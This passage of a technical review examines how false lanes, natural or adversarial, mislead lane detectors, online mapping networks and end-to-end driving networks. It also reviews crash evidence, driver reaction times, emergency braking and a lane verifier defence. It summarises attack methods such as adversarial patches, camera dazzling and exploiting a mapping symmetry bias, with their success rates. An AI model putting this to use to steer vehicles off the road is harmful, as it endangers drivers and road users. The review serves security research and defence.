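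The researchers then connected eight of their simulated scenes to openpilot and ran each five times at a 45 mph speed limit. They counted a failure when the car exceeded the local-road limit of 0.285 m within 2.5 s. In the road-damage scenes, the car exceeded this limit in 92.31% of frames. One set of tyre marks led it into a wall. Nobody had designed those marks to steer a car, but the researchers had picked scenes they expected to be difficult.

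They also built four routes on a model landscape for a small robot car that steered by LaneATT. The car completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. When shadows hid part of a lane line, the detector misplaced the centre of the lane and the robot turned the wrong way. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the robot's steering was crude. It could only go left, right or straight ahead, updated every half second, without the smoothing that a road car has.

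The benchmark images come from a simulator, so it is unclear how large the losses would be on real roads. People rated the images almost as natural as photographs, at 3.89 out of 5 compared with 3.98, but lane detectors were more sensitive to the difference. A LaneATT network trained on the real highway images in TuSimple had an F1 score of 96.77% on that set and 48.34% on the benchmark. Further training on simulated roads without illusions raised the benchmark score to 62.92%, so part of the gap came from the simulator's appearance rather than the illusions.

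Extra training can also recover some of the lost accuracy. The researchers took images that detectors had handled badly, cut out regions where the network's attention didn't match the real lanes, and mixed them into other training images. This improved accuracy by 4.23 points on average, compared with 1.24 for older methods of making networks more robust.

The benchmark measures how badly detectors perform when an illusion is in view, but not how often drivers encounter one, and its 14 types of illusion don't include worn paint. Its main value for the study of attacks is to show that false lanes can appear without an attacker, for example from railings in low sun. A carmaker that dismisses deliberate attacks as too unlikely therefore still has to deal with false lanes.

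### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a 2017 Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its 38-year-old driver. No attacker was involved. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates serious transport accidents, adopted its final report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, in 2020.

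The car was travelling south on US Highway 101. According to the NTSB's summary of the case, the road has six southbound lanes at that point, and the far-left one is an exit lane to State Route 85. The concrete barrier stands where the two highways divide. Lane-centring errors are especially dangerous there, because a car that follows neither road heads towards the barrier with no shoulder on which to recover.

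Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. Investigators quoted in Fully Loaded's *Vehicle drove into damaged 'crash cushion', according to preliminary US report* said the car sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph in the final three seconds, and they found no braking or evasive steering. At the average of those speeds, the car covered about 89 m. Its kinetic energy rose by about 30%, since energy grows with the square of speed. When adaptive cruise control is also on, a car heading the wrong way may be accelerating too.

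The driver did not correct the course either. Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary findings that the car had not sensed his hands on the wheel for the last six seconds, more than twice the 2.5 s that Sato and colleagues allowed an attentive driver. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the NTSB later found that he had relied too much on Autopilot and that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. It also called Tesla's method of checking that drivers were engaged ineffective and named it as a contributing factor.

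The state of the barrier made the crash worse. The NTSB found that the crash attenuator, a cushion meant to absorb impacts at the end of the barrier, was already damaged and not working. According to Insurance Journal (2019), a Toyota Prius had hit the same attenuator 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph, and its driver had survived without major injuries. California's transport department had not repaired it. The earlier crash suggests that the same steering error might have been survivable with a working attenuator, although two crashes in different cars aren't a controlled comparison.

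A record of speed, braking and hands on the wheel can't establish whether the car was following a false lane. Investigators have to compare the lines the detector reported with the paint on the road, frame by frame. The Mountain View crash does show that a car and its driver can both fail to intervene. This matters for attacks because Sato and colleagues left the driver and automatic emergency braking out of their simulated collisions, and a reader could fairly object that one or the other would prevent a collision on a real road.

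The crash is much weaker evidence that an attacker could cause the same outcome on purpose. The attacker would have to make the detector report a false lane close to a solid obstacle, keep it there long enough for the car to respond, and do both while the driver was looking away. The staged tests met the first two conditions, but with cardboard barriers or an empty oncoming lane. The attacker can't control the third, but when many cars pass the same spot, the attack doesn't require any particular driver to be distracted.

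## False lanes in planners, online maps and end-to-end driving networks

The cars described so far steer almost directly from the detected lane lines. More elaborate systems first combine the lines with the positions of other cars, the edges of the road and a planned route. A false lane can then cause several kinds of error, but the other information may also contradict it. In other systems, a single network turns the camera image into a path without a separate lane detection stage.

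### One false line in a modular planner

A modular driving system has separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. The planner usually works from a lane graph, a data structure that records each lane's borders and centre line, and which lanes lie beside it or continue from it. Several programs use the same graph, so one wrong line can affect the plan in more than one way.

Suppose a road has two lanes in the same direction, each 3.6 m wide. An automated car is in the left lane, level with another car in the right lane. Both cars are 1.8 m wide and centred in their lanes, which leaves a gap of 1.8 m between them. The automated car's perception software then places the line between the lanes 1 m too far to the right.

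This changes the drivable area, the region where the planner may put the car. In ordinary lane keeping, the drivable area is the car's own lane, which is now 4.6 m wide in the graph and includes a metre of the neighbouring lane. The reference line, which the planned path is meant to stay close to, moves 0.5 m to the right, as the desired path did in simpler cars.

The prediction program estimates where other cars will go. If it assumes that drivers keep to the middle of their lane, it also places the middle of the right lane 0.5 m too far right and predicts that the other car will move over by that distance. The planned gap therefore stays at 1.8 m, but the other driver has no reason to move, so the real gap shrinks to 1.3 m.

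Lane changes also depend on the graph. The right lane now measures only 2.6 m, so a planner with a minimum lane width might reject it as an escape route. If the perception software instead misclassified a solid line as broken, the planner might allow a lane change that the real markings forbid.

The planner can notice the problem from the other car's position, which the software measures without using the lane lines. As the gap closes, the measured position stops matching the prediction. This check could prevent a collision with the other car, but it wouldn't help if a false line led towards an empty verge.

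Planners differ in how much they rely on lanes to predict traffic. According to *SoK*, a survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) of attacks on autonomous vehicle sensors, Baidu's open-source Apollo software uses a neural network to predict another vehicle's path only when that vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, it predicts the path mainly from lane information. According to the survey, this limits attacks in which a car drives along a strange path to confuse the predictor. The same design probably leaves Apollo more exposed to a false lane, although the survey doesn't test this.

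### Online maps that straighten a fork

Some cars map the road as they drive instead of relying only on a premade map. A neural network typically combines images from cameras around the car and draws road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings as seen from above. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Lou, Xu and colleagues found that such networks tend to draw both sides of the road alike. At a fork where one side turns off and the other continues straight, the network may draw both sides straight and leave out the turn.

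Mapping networks can draw asymmetric roads as symmetric even without an attack. In a test of two 2023 networks on 100 asymmetric scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, MapTR drew 31 scenes as symmetric and VectorMapNet drew 60. One likely reason is that only about a quarter of the training scenes were asymmetric. Another is that the network uses each map element as context for drawing the others, so a straight boundary on one side can influence the one opposite.

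MapTR's uncertainty score was also lower when it wrongly drew an asymmetric road as symmetric (0.178) than when it drew a road as asymmetric (0.464). The researchers measured uncertainty by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and recording how much its output varied. A planner that treated low uncertainty as a sign of a good map would therefore accept many of the straightened forks.

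Lou and colleagues then exploited the bias by dazzling the cameras or putting an adversarial patch in view. Their road straightening attack removes a turn from the map. Their early turn attack moves the mapped boundary outwards before the real turn begins, so a planner may steer into the road's actual edge.

The straightening attacks mainly reduced MapTR's accuracy on boundaries and dividers. With the patch, its average precision for boundaries, a score out of 100 for finding map elements in the right place, fell from 48.9 to about 39. Dazzling lowered the score for dividers from 54.2 to 44.4. The score for pedestrian crossings fell by less than two points in either case.

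The researchers gave the maps to a conventional path planner and counted two kinds of failure in 100 asymmetric frames. They called a goal unreachable if the planner found no valid path to at least one destination point, and a path unsafe if it crossed the real edge of the road. The table gives the straightening attack's effect on unreachable goals and the early-turn attack's effect on unsafe paths.

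| Mapping network | Unreachable goal: no attack | Dazzled | Patch | Unsafe path: no attack | Dazzled | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 27% | 44% | 44% | 10% | 27% | 21% |
| MapQR | 17% | 30% | 26% | 18% | 31% | 29% |
| GeMap | 19% | 36% | 39% | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| GeMap with lidar | 15% | 27% | 26% | 10% | 18% | 16% |

(For MapTR's unsafe paths, another table in the study gives 26% and 17% under attack.)

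Even without an attack, the planner produced an unsafe path in at least one frame in ten. A car with that failure rate couldn't drive on public roads, so commercial cars presumably have safeguards that this set-up lacked. The planner also worked from single frames, whereas a real car would plan again as it moved. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the interference weakens once the car has passed it. The percentages count frames with an unsafe path and don't measure how many drives would end in a crash.

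Small losses of map accuracy could still make planned paths unsafe. When dazzling shifted a turn, MapTR's average precision for boundaries fell by only 2.7 points, but the share of unsafe paths rose by 17 points. A more general search method lowered the precision slightly further but produced fewer unsafe paths (21%). Like the accuracy scores for lane detectors, average precision doesn't measure whether the error lies where the car will drive.

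When the researchers ignored the symmetry bias and chose the best of a set of random positions, dazzling the cameras still raised the share of unsafe paths from 10% to 22%, so most of dazzling's effect did not depend on the bias. The patch depended on it much more, reaching only 11% with random search but 21% with the targeted method. On symmetric roads, attacks that tried to make the two sides look different lowered the boundary score by only about one point, so an ordinary straight road is much less exposed to this weakness than a fork or a merge.

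The researchers also tested MapTR on images from a real car on closed roads. In eight asymmetric scenes, it drew the road as straight once without an attack, eight times when the camera was dazzled and seven times with a patch. Dazzling made it draw an early turn in only three scenes, and the patch did so in two. In another scene, MapTR drew the road as straight without an attack because a passing vehicle hid the start of the turn. These tests checked only the map, and the car didn't steer by it.

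Further training on asymmetric scenes reduced unreachable goals from 44% to 33% under dazzling, but only to 41% with the patch. Changing the training data can weaken the bias, but the remaining error suggests that the imbalance in that data wasn't its only cause.

### Networks that output a path or curvature

An end-to-end driving network learns to turn camera images into a driving decision without passing hand-designed lane lines to a separate planner. It may output waypoints (points the car should pass through), steering and braking commands, or a curvature *κ*, which is 1 divided by the radius of the arc the car should follow. The angle of the front wheels is roughly the wheelbase multiplied by *κ*.

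If an altered road makes such a network output a curvature of 0.0025 per metre on a straight road, the car follows an arc with a radius of 400 m, as in the earlier pure-pursuit example. At 45 mph, the car reaches the highway threshold in about 1.2 s if the error persists, not counting the time the steering needs to turn. The software doesn't have to detect a false lane line for this to happen, because the network has learned which parts of an image go with which path, and an attacker can change those parts directly.

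Some end-to-end networks still draw lanes or maps as a side output. Lou and colleagues attacked VAD, one such network from 2023. Its map score fell from 50.8 to as low as 19.4, and the average error in its predicted path over the next three seconds rose from 0.77 m to about 3.7 m. The path error was almost the same in all four tests, whether the attack aimed to hide a turn or bring it forward, so the attack probably disrupted the network in general more than it steered it towards a chosen path. VAD also only processed recorded images, so its errors couldn't affect what it received next.

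openpilot is the clearest example of this design in cars on the road. According to comma.ai's notes for *commaai/openpilot v0.9.6*, that release introduced a driving model that "directly outputs curvature for lateral control". The two later series mainly changed how the company trains the network. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, comma.ai's account of the method, train it in a simulator where its own steering determines what it receives next. They build the simulator either by reprojecting recorded images to a new viewpoint or with a second network, a world model, that has learned to generate them. Practice of this kind should help a network recover when it drifts off course, but that isn't the same as practice on roads that somebody has altered.

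This, together with comma.ai's statement that its models have not referenced lane lines since 2021, means that the lane lines openpilot reports almost certainly no longer determine its path. They may still affect a display or a warning, where an error wouldn't turn the wheel. The evidence is the company's own description, which is weaker than tracing the signals through the code.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also treats the path and the lane lines as separate outputs. To simulate a steering attack on openpilot 0.9.7, the researchers changed the network's desired-curvature output and left the lane lines unchanged. They took the size of the error from earlier attack studies, so their simulations can show how a wrong curvature affects the car, but not how easily a patch could cause one in that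 version.

### Complete driving agents in CARLA

An end-to-end network rarely controls a car alone. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how the rest of the driving software responds when the network makes a wrong prediction. They ran their tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on three complete driving programs, or agents, from its public competition: NEAT (2021), Rails (2021) and TCP (2022). The attacker knew the parameters of each agent's network but couldn't alter the agent's other modules or GPS signal.

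Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. The researchers also designed patches to steer the car into the oncoming lane on a straight road or make it miss a right turn. These made the networks in TCP and NEAT predict the wrong direction, but both cars stayed in their lane.

GPS-based rules overrode the networks' predictions. Each agent had a series of target points along its route. If the predicted waypoints pointed too far away from the next target, the agent steered towards the target instead. These rules kept the car in its lane even when the researchers replaced the network's prediction with a constant left turn.

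Wong and colleagues then switched off the rules. The patch now made TCP leave its lane, which is strong evidence that the rules had protected it. NEAT still made the turn, and they think its PID controller was probably responsible. However, with the rules off, the same controller followed a constant wrong direction and took the car out of its lane, so it can't always block a false direction. The patch's effect on NEAT may have been too weak or too brief.

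Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rules make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. Elsewhere, an attack might or might not succeed. They tested driving on only one straight stretch of road and one turn, with the simulator's lighting effects on the patches switched off. They also designed the patches to mislead the network, not to get past the rules. An attacker who knew the rules might look for a smaller error that didn't trigger them.

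The rules could correct the network's steering by comparing it with the direction to the GPS target, but they had no basis for overruling its braking because the target contains no information about whether the road ahead is clear.

### Where errors fade and where they grow

Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers to find out when a sensor error affects a vehicle's movement. For each attack, they drew a graph of the errors it causes in successive modules and the conditions under which one error leads to the next. They rated each error for intensity, continuity from frame to frame, and precision, meaning how well the attacker controls it. The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. The survey leaves out end-to-end networks.

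In the graph for an attack on lane detection, a patch causes a lane error, the lane error causes a planning error, and the car leaves the road. The lane error must persist from frame to frame, but the graph includes no condition about other sensors. By contrast, several of the attacks on object detection work only if the system uses the camera alone or gives it more weight than its other sensors. This is probably because the cars that researchers have attacked took their lane lines from a single camera.

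Errors tend to fade when software compares them with data from other moments or other sensors. A Kalman filter, for example, weighs each new measurement against a prediction from earlier ones, which can correct a brief fault. Apollo smooths the recorded tracks of other vehicles before predicting their movement, and may make no prediction for a vehicle that is barely moving. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, partly reduced the errors in the map experiments. Dazzling raised GeMap's rate of unsafe paths by 16 percentage points when it used cameras alone, and by eight when it also used lidar.

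Tracking and prediction can also make errors grow. Tracking software fills in frames where it briefly loses an object, so it can turn an intermittent false detection into a continuous one. A small error also grows the further ahead the software predicts. If a false lane points 2° to one side and the software predicts that another car will follow it at 20 metres a second, the predicted position will be off by about 2.1 m after three seconds. In a demonstration by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, an error of less than a metre in a car's estimate of its own position led the software to predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

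The researchers found that prediction errors lead to braking or a collision only in particular traffic situations. The misplaced car in the example wouldn't matter on an empty road, but it could trigger hard braking if its predicted path crossed the automated car's. Other modules can also replace one hazard with another. If the planner finds no route through a false boundary, the car may stop or miss its exit instead of leaving the road. That is often safer, but a sudden stop on a busy highway can cause a rear-end crash.

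An extra module reduces a false lane's effect on steering only if it uses information that the altered scene didn't affect and can change the steering. The GPS rules in TCP and NEAT met both conditions. A prediction program that relies on the same false lane graph has no unaffected information and can't change the steering, and it spreads the error to the expected movements of other cars.

Even the GPS rules would be less useful for ordinary lane centring. The driver doesn't have to enter a destination, so the car may have no target point to compare with its path. The rules also respond to large errors in direction, whereas a steady error of less than 1° can take a car out of a highway lane. The agents' resistance in CARLA is therefore weak evidence that Level 2 cars on the road can resist a false lane.

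## Whether the driver or emergency braking can stop the error

On recorded roads, the attacks by Sato and colleagues took openpilot 0.7.0 to the edge of its lane in about 0.9 s on average. To keep the car in its lane, a driver or an automatic safeguard has to notice and correct the error within roughly that time. A slower response can prevent a crash only if there is room beyond the lane line.

### Where the 2.5 seconds come from

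Sato and colleagues took their 2.5 s limit from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 s for a driver to see and recognise a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 s to act. The total is 2.5 to 2.75 s. British guidance and the American National Safety Council use 3 s. Sato and colleagues chose the lowest figure to avoid overstating their attack, because a longer limit would have counted slower departures as successes.

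These figures normally describe how long drivers take to brake, not to steer. Sato and colleagues argue that when a car steers itself, its driver has to start steering much as an ordinary driver has to start braking. They also expected real drivers to take longer than 2.5 s, and cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 s after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working.

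### How quickly drivers of Level 2 cars respond

In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) measured the steering reactions of 32 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a Level 2 system modelled on road tests of a Volkswagen and a Tesla. After almost 9 km without a fault, the car ran wide in a bend and crossed into the oncoming lane as another car approached. One participant was steering by hand at the time, and none of the other 31 kept the car in its lane.

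The drivers took between 1.18 and 1.74 s to react by steering, counted from when the car began to cross the centre line. Earlier research suggests that drivers who are already steering by hand take 0.6 to 1.2 s in an urgent and surprising situation. Part of the difference is the time needed to put hands back on the wheel, which one earlier study measured at about 0.3 s. The simulated system followed international rules that let drivers take their hands off the wheel for 15 s before a reminder appears.

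If an attack takes 0.9 s to bring the car to the line, drivers like these would begin to steer 2.1 to 2.6 s after the false lane first affected the car. So 2.5 s is a reasonable limit for attentive drivers, even though it was meant for braking. The participants were undistracted and no older than 46, so many real drivers would probably take longer.

Drivers can respond before the car reaches the line if it drifts slowly enough. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested this by adding a constant steering error to a simulated car in a bend, with no warning. They varied the time *F* that the car would take to reach the edge of the road if the driver did nothing. From their results, the average reaction time in seconds is about:

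*R* = 0.64*F* − 0.33

For a drift that would reach the edge in 4.7 s, drivers took over after about 2.7 s, 2 s before the car would have reached it. One explanation is that people add up small errors over time and act once the total is large enough. The formula shouldn't be applied to a car that leaves its lane in 0.9 s, because it would give a reaction time of 0.25 s, which is less than the average of 0.45 s that accident investigators allow just for a driver to process the danger and choose an action.

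Drivers in this experiment left the road only nine times, but they knew their task was to catch steering errors, and every 15-second trial contained one. When drivers also did a memory task, pressing a button each time they heard certain letters and keeping count, their safety margin fell by about 0.1 s and their steering corrections were about 12% smaller. Most of the unexplained variation was between responses by the same driver, so a driver who reacts quickly once may be slow the next time. When Mole and colleagues used their model to simulate plausible failures on real roads, it predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

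Estimates from other research vary much more. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on cars that ask the driver to take over. In one collection of 520 cases, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s between studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 s. Another collection of 1,143 cases from four manufacturers had a mean of 1.14 s. These times start when the car asks for help, but a false lane produces no such request, so the driver must first notice the problem. Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, so a safeguard designed for the average driver will fail a substantial minority.

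Taking over the steering doesn't immediately restore good control either. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites earlier work in which drivers who had just taken over from automatic steering moved further sideways while avoiding an obstacle than drivers who had been steering all along.

### Lane departure warnings come late

A lane departure warning could help the driver notice the error sooner, but in two studies the warnings came late. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the warnings by driving two production Level 2 cars through bends on a closed track. When the cars ran wide, the warnings sounded only 0.42 to 0.79 s before the cars left the lane. In the simulator study by Paula and colleagues, the warning came 0.35 s after the car crossed the line, and by then every participant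 had recognised the need to act.

In the track tests, lane keeping also switched off as soon as the warning sounded. A driver who relied on the warning would have had about half a second to put their hands on the wheel and steer, with no help from the car.

Li and colleagues conclude that a driver needs at least 1.87 s to take over the steering safely. They added 0.47 s, the shortest average warning time for either car, to 1.40 s, the average time left before a collision when test drivers took over in separate trials with stationary obstacles. This sum doesn't measure how long a driver needs to correct a steering error. The test drivers had also been told to intervene once a collision was 2 s away or less, which partly determined the 1.40 s.

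The same study describes a real crash from October 2022, in which a Level 2 car took a motorway exit at 111 km/h. Its automatic steering switched off without a warning 2.4 s before impact. The driver braked and steered about 1.65 s later, a delay within the range that Paula and colleagues measured. This response came 0.75 s before impact, too late to prevent the crash, but it reduced the car's kinetic energy by almost 40%, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

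### The Toyota Camry trial

Sato and colleagues installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry to test whether a car's other safety features would stop the error. openpilot provided lane centring, lane departure warning and adaptive cruise control, while Toyota's system provided collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The researchers placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane on a little-used dead-end road and drove at about 28 mph, the lowest speed at which openpilot would engage in this car.

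While the car was moving on an unaltered road, the researchers injected errors recorded in their simulator into the lane detector's output. The trial therefore tests what happens after the detector makes these errors, but not whether an altered road could cause them.

The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the injected error, five times with its front and five times with its side. In ten runs without the error, it never touched them. The safety features responded as follows:

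| Feature | Response in the ten runs with the error |
|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | Silent every time |
| Adaptive cruise control | No action, because it detected no vehicle to follow |
| Collision warning | Sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 s before impact |
| Automatic emergency braking | Never triggered |

The lane departure warning did not trigger because it used the same lane detector as the steering, and the car was correctly positioned within the false lane. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two safeguards fail together because both depend on the same faulty part or input.

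The collision warning came 0.46 s before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. At 28 mph, the car was then 5.8 m from the boxes. If emergency braking had started at the moment of the warning, at a full 8 m/s², the car would still have hit the boxes, but at about 18 mph and with nearly 60% less energy.

According to Toyota's manual, emergency braking activates only when a collision is extremely likely, which may explain why it never activated. Sato and colleagues also cite a report that emergency braking fails to prevent 60% of crashes, but that report was about pedestrians, so it is weak evidence about cars veering towards barriers.

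The cardboard boxes may have been harder for the Camry to detect than a real barrier. In track tests by Li and colleagues, neither car recognised a cardboard box directly ahead at 60 km/h, although one recognised a stationary car. But the Camry's collision warning sounded in half the runs, so the car could sometimes detect the boxes and still didn't brake. Ten runs with one car are good evidence that these safeguards can all fail at once, but not of how often they would fail in other cars.

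### Drivers and emergency braking in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested combinations of safeguards on openpilot 0.9.7, a newer version that outputs a curvature instead of following detected lane lines. They too injected errors into the software, so neither study tested the safeguards against errors caused by a physical scene.

The simulated car travelled at 50 mph and approached slower traffic in six situations. A simulated driver noticed a problem when the lane departure warning triggered or the car came within 0.5 m of a line, and steered back to the centre of the lane 2.5 s later. The driver also braked after the same delay in response to a collision warning, unexpected acceleration or a vehicle that was too close.

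Emergency braking was off, used the same corrupted data as openpilot, or used an independent sensor. A separate command check blocked acceleration, braking and other commands that fell outside a preset range. The next table gives the share of accidents that each combination prevented, with 120 runs planned for each. Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident.

| Safeguards | Steering error only | Steering error and false distance to the vehicle ahead |
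|---|---|---|
| Driver | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command check | 46% | 38% |
| Emergency braking, shared data | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking, independent sensor | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, command check and emergency braking, shared data | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, command check and emergency braking, independent sensor | 53% | 52% |

No combination prevented much more than half of the accidents caused by a steering error alone. In these accidents, the differences between combinations that included a driver are small enough to be due to chance.

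In the first column, an independent sensor made almost no difference to emergency braking because the steering error didn't corrupt the measured distance to the vehicle ahead, so braking on "shared data" still used the correct distance. When the researchers corrupted only that distance, braking with an independent sensor prevented every accident, while braking on the false shared data prevented 19%. This is strong evidence that independent sensors help emergency braking do the job it was designed for, but it doesn't show that they help against a false lane.

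Emergency braking prevented about 40% of sideways accidents, but only because there was always a slower vehicle ahead. The car braked for that vehicle and stopped before leaving the lane, but on an empty road it would have had nothing to brake for.

The simulated brakes also engaged much earlier than the Camry's. They applied 90% of full braking once the time to collision, in seconds, fell below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. At 50 mph the threshold is 5.9 s, so the car would brake hard about 53 m behind a vehicle travelling at 30 mph. A production car that braked this early would annoy its driver and might cause rear-end collisions, so the 40% is probably too high for ordinary cars.

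The simulation also favored lane departure warning, because Chen and colleagues changed the curvature but not the lane lines. The warning could therefore still detect that the car was leaving its lane. An altered road might mislead both the steering and the warning, as the error injected into the Camry did.

### Faster reactions and conflicting safeguards

The researchers repeated the runs with faster and slower drivers and no other safeguards.

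| Driver's reaction time | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented, steering error only | 78% | 56% | 58% | 48% | 53% | 40% |

Faster reactions help, but most of the improvement comes between 1.5 and 1.0 s. Real drivers in the Level 2 simulator study needed at least 1.18 s, so few would reach the best result in the table. Even a driver who reacted in 1.0 s failed to prevent more than a fifth of the accidents.

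The result for the slowest driver, who reacts after 3.5 s, is surprisingly good. According to the bicycle model, the largest steering error in the study, 10° at the steering wheel, would take the car out of a highway lane in about a second, too soon for this driver to stop it by steering. Some of the prevented accidents must therefore have involved slower drifts, or a driver who had already begun to brake for the vehicle ahead. The reaction-time results are useful for comparing drivers, but not for estimating how often a driver would stop a fast attack.

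Slippery roads make recovery harder. Together, the driver, the command check and braking on shared data prevented 47% of accidents from steering errors on a dry road, but only 18% when friction was a quarter of normal, roughly as on ice. Halving normal friction, as heavy rain might, made almost no difference.

Adding safeguards sometimes made the outcome worse. When both steering and distance were wrong, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, the driver and command check prevented 38%, and the driver, command check and emergency braking together prevented 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate with all three to emergency braking, which had the highest priority and could override a driver who was trying to steer. This can't be the full explanation, because adding braking to the driver and command check improved the result. The command check may have interfered with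 the driver's response, but they didn't test this.

A backup controller had a similar problem. The researchers trained a neural network on normal driving and let it take over when its commands differed too much from openpilot's. The network received correct sensor data throughout, yet it prevented only 40% of accidents caused by steering errors. When only the distance to the vehicle ahead was wrong, it avoided nearly all collisions with that vehicle, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of runs.

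### Why braking doesn't keep a car on the road

Emergency braking systems detect objects that the car is about to hit. As Zhou, Chen and colleagues explain in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2025), most use a camera and radar to estimate the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. A lane line, a grass verge or a drop at the edge of the road is not an obstacle of that kind, and an empty oncoming lane contains no such obstacle until another vehicle appears in it.

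Even if the system could detect that the car was leaving the road, braking wouldn't correct the steering. In the bicycle model, a car with its wheels at a fixed angle follows the same arc at any speed. Braking only slows the car along that arc, so the car has to stop completely to avoid crossing the line.

In the earlier example, a car at 45 mph on an arc with a radius of 400 m moves 0.735 m sideways after travelling only 24 m. The United Nations rule for emergency braking requires a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², which would stop the car in 40 m. At 8 m/s², stopping takes 25 m, so the car would still cross the line slightly even if it braked from the start of the turn.

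Emergency braking also has difficulty with a barrier beside the road, because the barrier runs almost parallel to the car and isn't in its path until the car turns towards it. The system then has to predict whether the car will hit the barrier or straighten up, as it would on any bend. A system that braked every time a barrier appeared briefly ahead would often brake unnecessarily.

Unnecessary braking is dangerous too. In the second part of their simulator study, Paula and colleagues made the car brake hard for a vehicle that had already turned out of its lane, while a truck followed behind. Of the 32 participants, 25 failed to override the brakes by pressing the accelerator, although half of the participants had received written instructions for doing so. Carmakers therefore have good reason to make emergency braking cautious, but that caution also makes it less useful against a false lane.

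### What emergency lane keeping could add

Emergency lane keeping steers the car back when it is about to leave the road or enter another vehicle's path. Unlike braking, it corrects the movement that a false lane causes, and it acts without waiting for the driver. None of the attack studies discussed here included it, so its value has to be estimated from how it works.

In the same example at 45 mph, the car is moving sideways at about 1.2 m/s when it reaches the line. Suppose the emergency function then steers the car back with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the limit that applied to the system in Paula's study. If the steering could change instantly, the car would go about 0.25 m over the line before turning back. If openpilot's limit on steering speed also applied to the emergency function, the car would go about 1 m over. An emergency function therefore needs to act before the car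 reaches the line, or steer back faster than lane centring can steer away. It also needs priority over lane centring, which would otherwise keep steering towards the false lane.

A safety system could not help if it used the same false lane as its reference. Road-edge detection instead uses the physical boundary of the road, such as a kerb, a barrier or the start of the grass. Radar or lidar can detect some of these boundaries without relying on paint. A camera-based edge detector would be less independent, since the attacks on online mapping networks moved road boundaries as well as lane dividers.

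Road-edge detection also can't prevent every dangerous lane departure. The Tesla that followed a false line across an intersection ended up in the oncoming lane, well inside the edges of the road. To stop that error, the car would need to detect which way traffic travels in the lane, or detect an approaching vehicle early enough to steer away from it.

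## Checking a detected lane before the car acts on it

Before steering by a detected line, a car could check it and reject it if it looks wrong. How well the check works depends largely on its input. A check that uses the same camera image as the lane detector adds little cost or delay, but whatever misled the detector may mislead the check too. A map, another sensor or the movement of other traffic gives more independent information, but these sources are not available on every road or in every car.

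### The lane verifier

Xu and colleagues built their check as a second, much smaller neural network that runs after the lane detector. This verifier doesn't search for lanes. It takes each line that the detector has reported and decides whether it is real or false, which is a much easier task. It needs only the image and the line's coordinates, so a carmaker could add it to almost any lane detector without retraining that detector. It works in four steps:

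1. The software fits a cubic polynomial to the detected points.
2. At each pixel along the curve, it calculates the slope and takes a short row of pixels centred on the curve and tilted to match.
3. It turns all the rows horizontal and stacks them. The result is a straightened strip of road, resized to 128 × 40 pixels, in which bends and perspective no longer change the line's shape.
4. A network with three layers classifies the strip as real or false.

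The strip from a real lane line has paint running straight down the middle, while one from a false line usually shows bare road there, perhaps with the real line drifting off to one side.

Xu and colleagues trained the verifier using the labelled lines in TuSimple as real examples. They made false examples by drawing curves that start on a real line and diverge from it further from the camera. They also trained the verifier on strips altered to fool it, and penalised it more for missing a false line than for rejecting a real one.

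With its threshold set to wrongly reject about 5% of real lines, the verifier detected 96% of the false lines from the whole-image attack on LaneNet, 90% when the attacker also targeted the verifier, and 98% of patch attacks. Removing the rejected lines reduced the mean IoU between the reported lanes and the attacker's target in the whole-image attack from 0.720 to 0.031, or to 0.046 when the attacker targeted both networks. The check took about 3 ms a frame and slowed the whole system from 29.8 to 27 frames a second.

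These are good results for a small network, but the 98% for patches is probably too high. The researchers cut the strip along the attacker's target curve to make the patch attack more stable. In a car, the software would instead fit a curve to whatever the detector reported, and part of that curve might still follow real paint, which should make the strip harder to reject.

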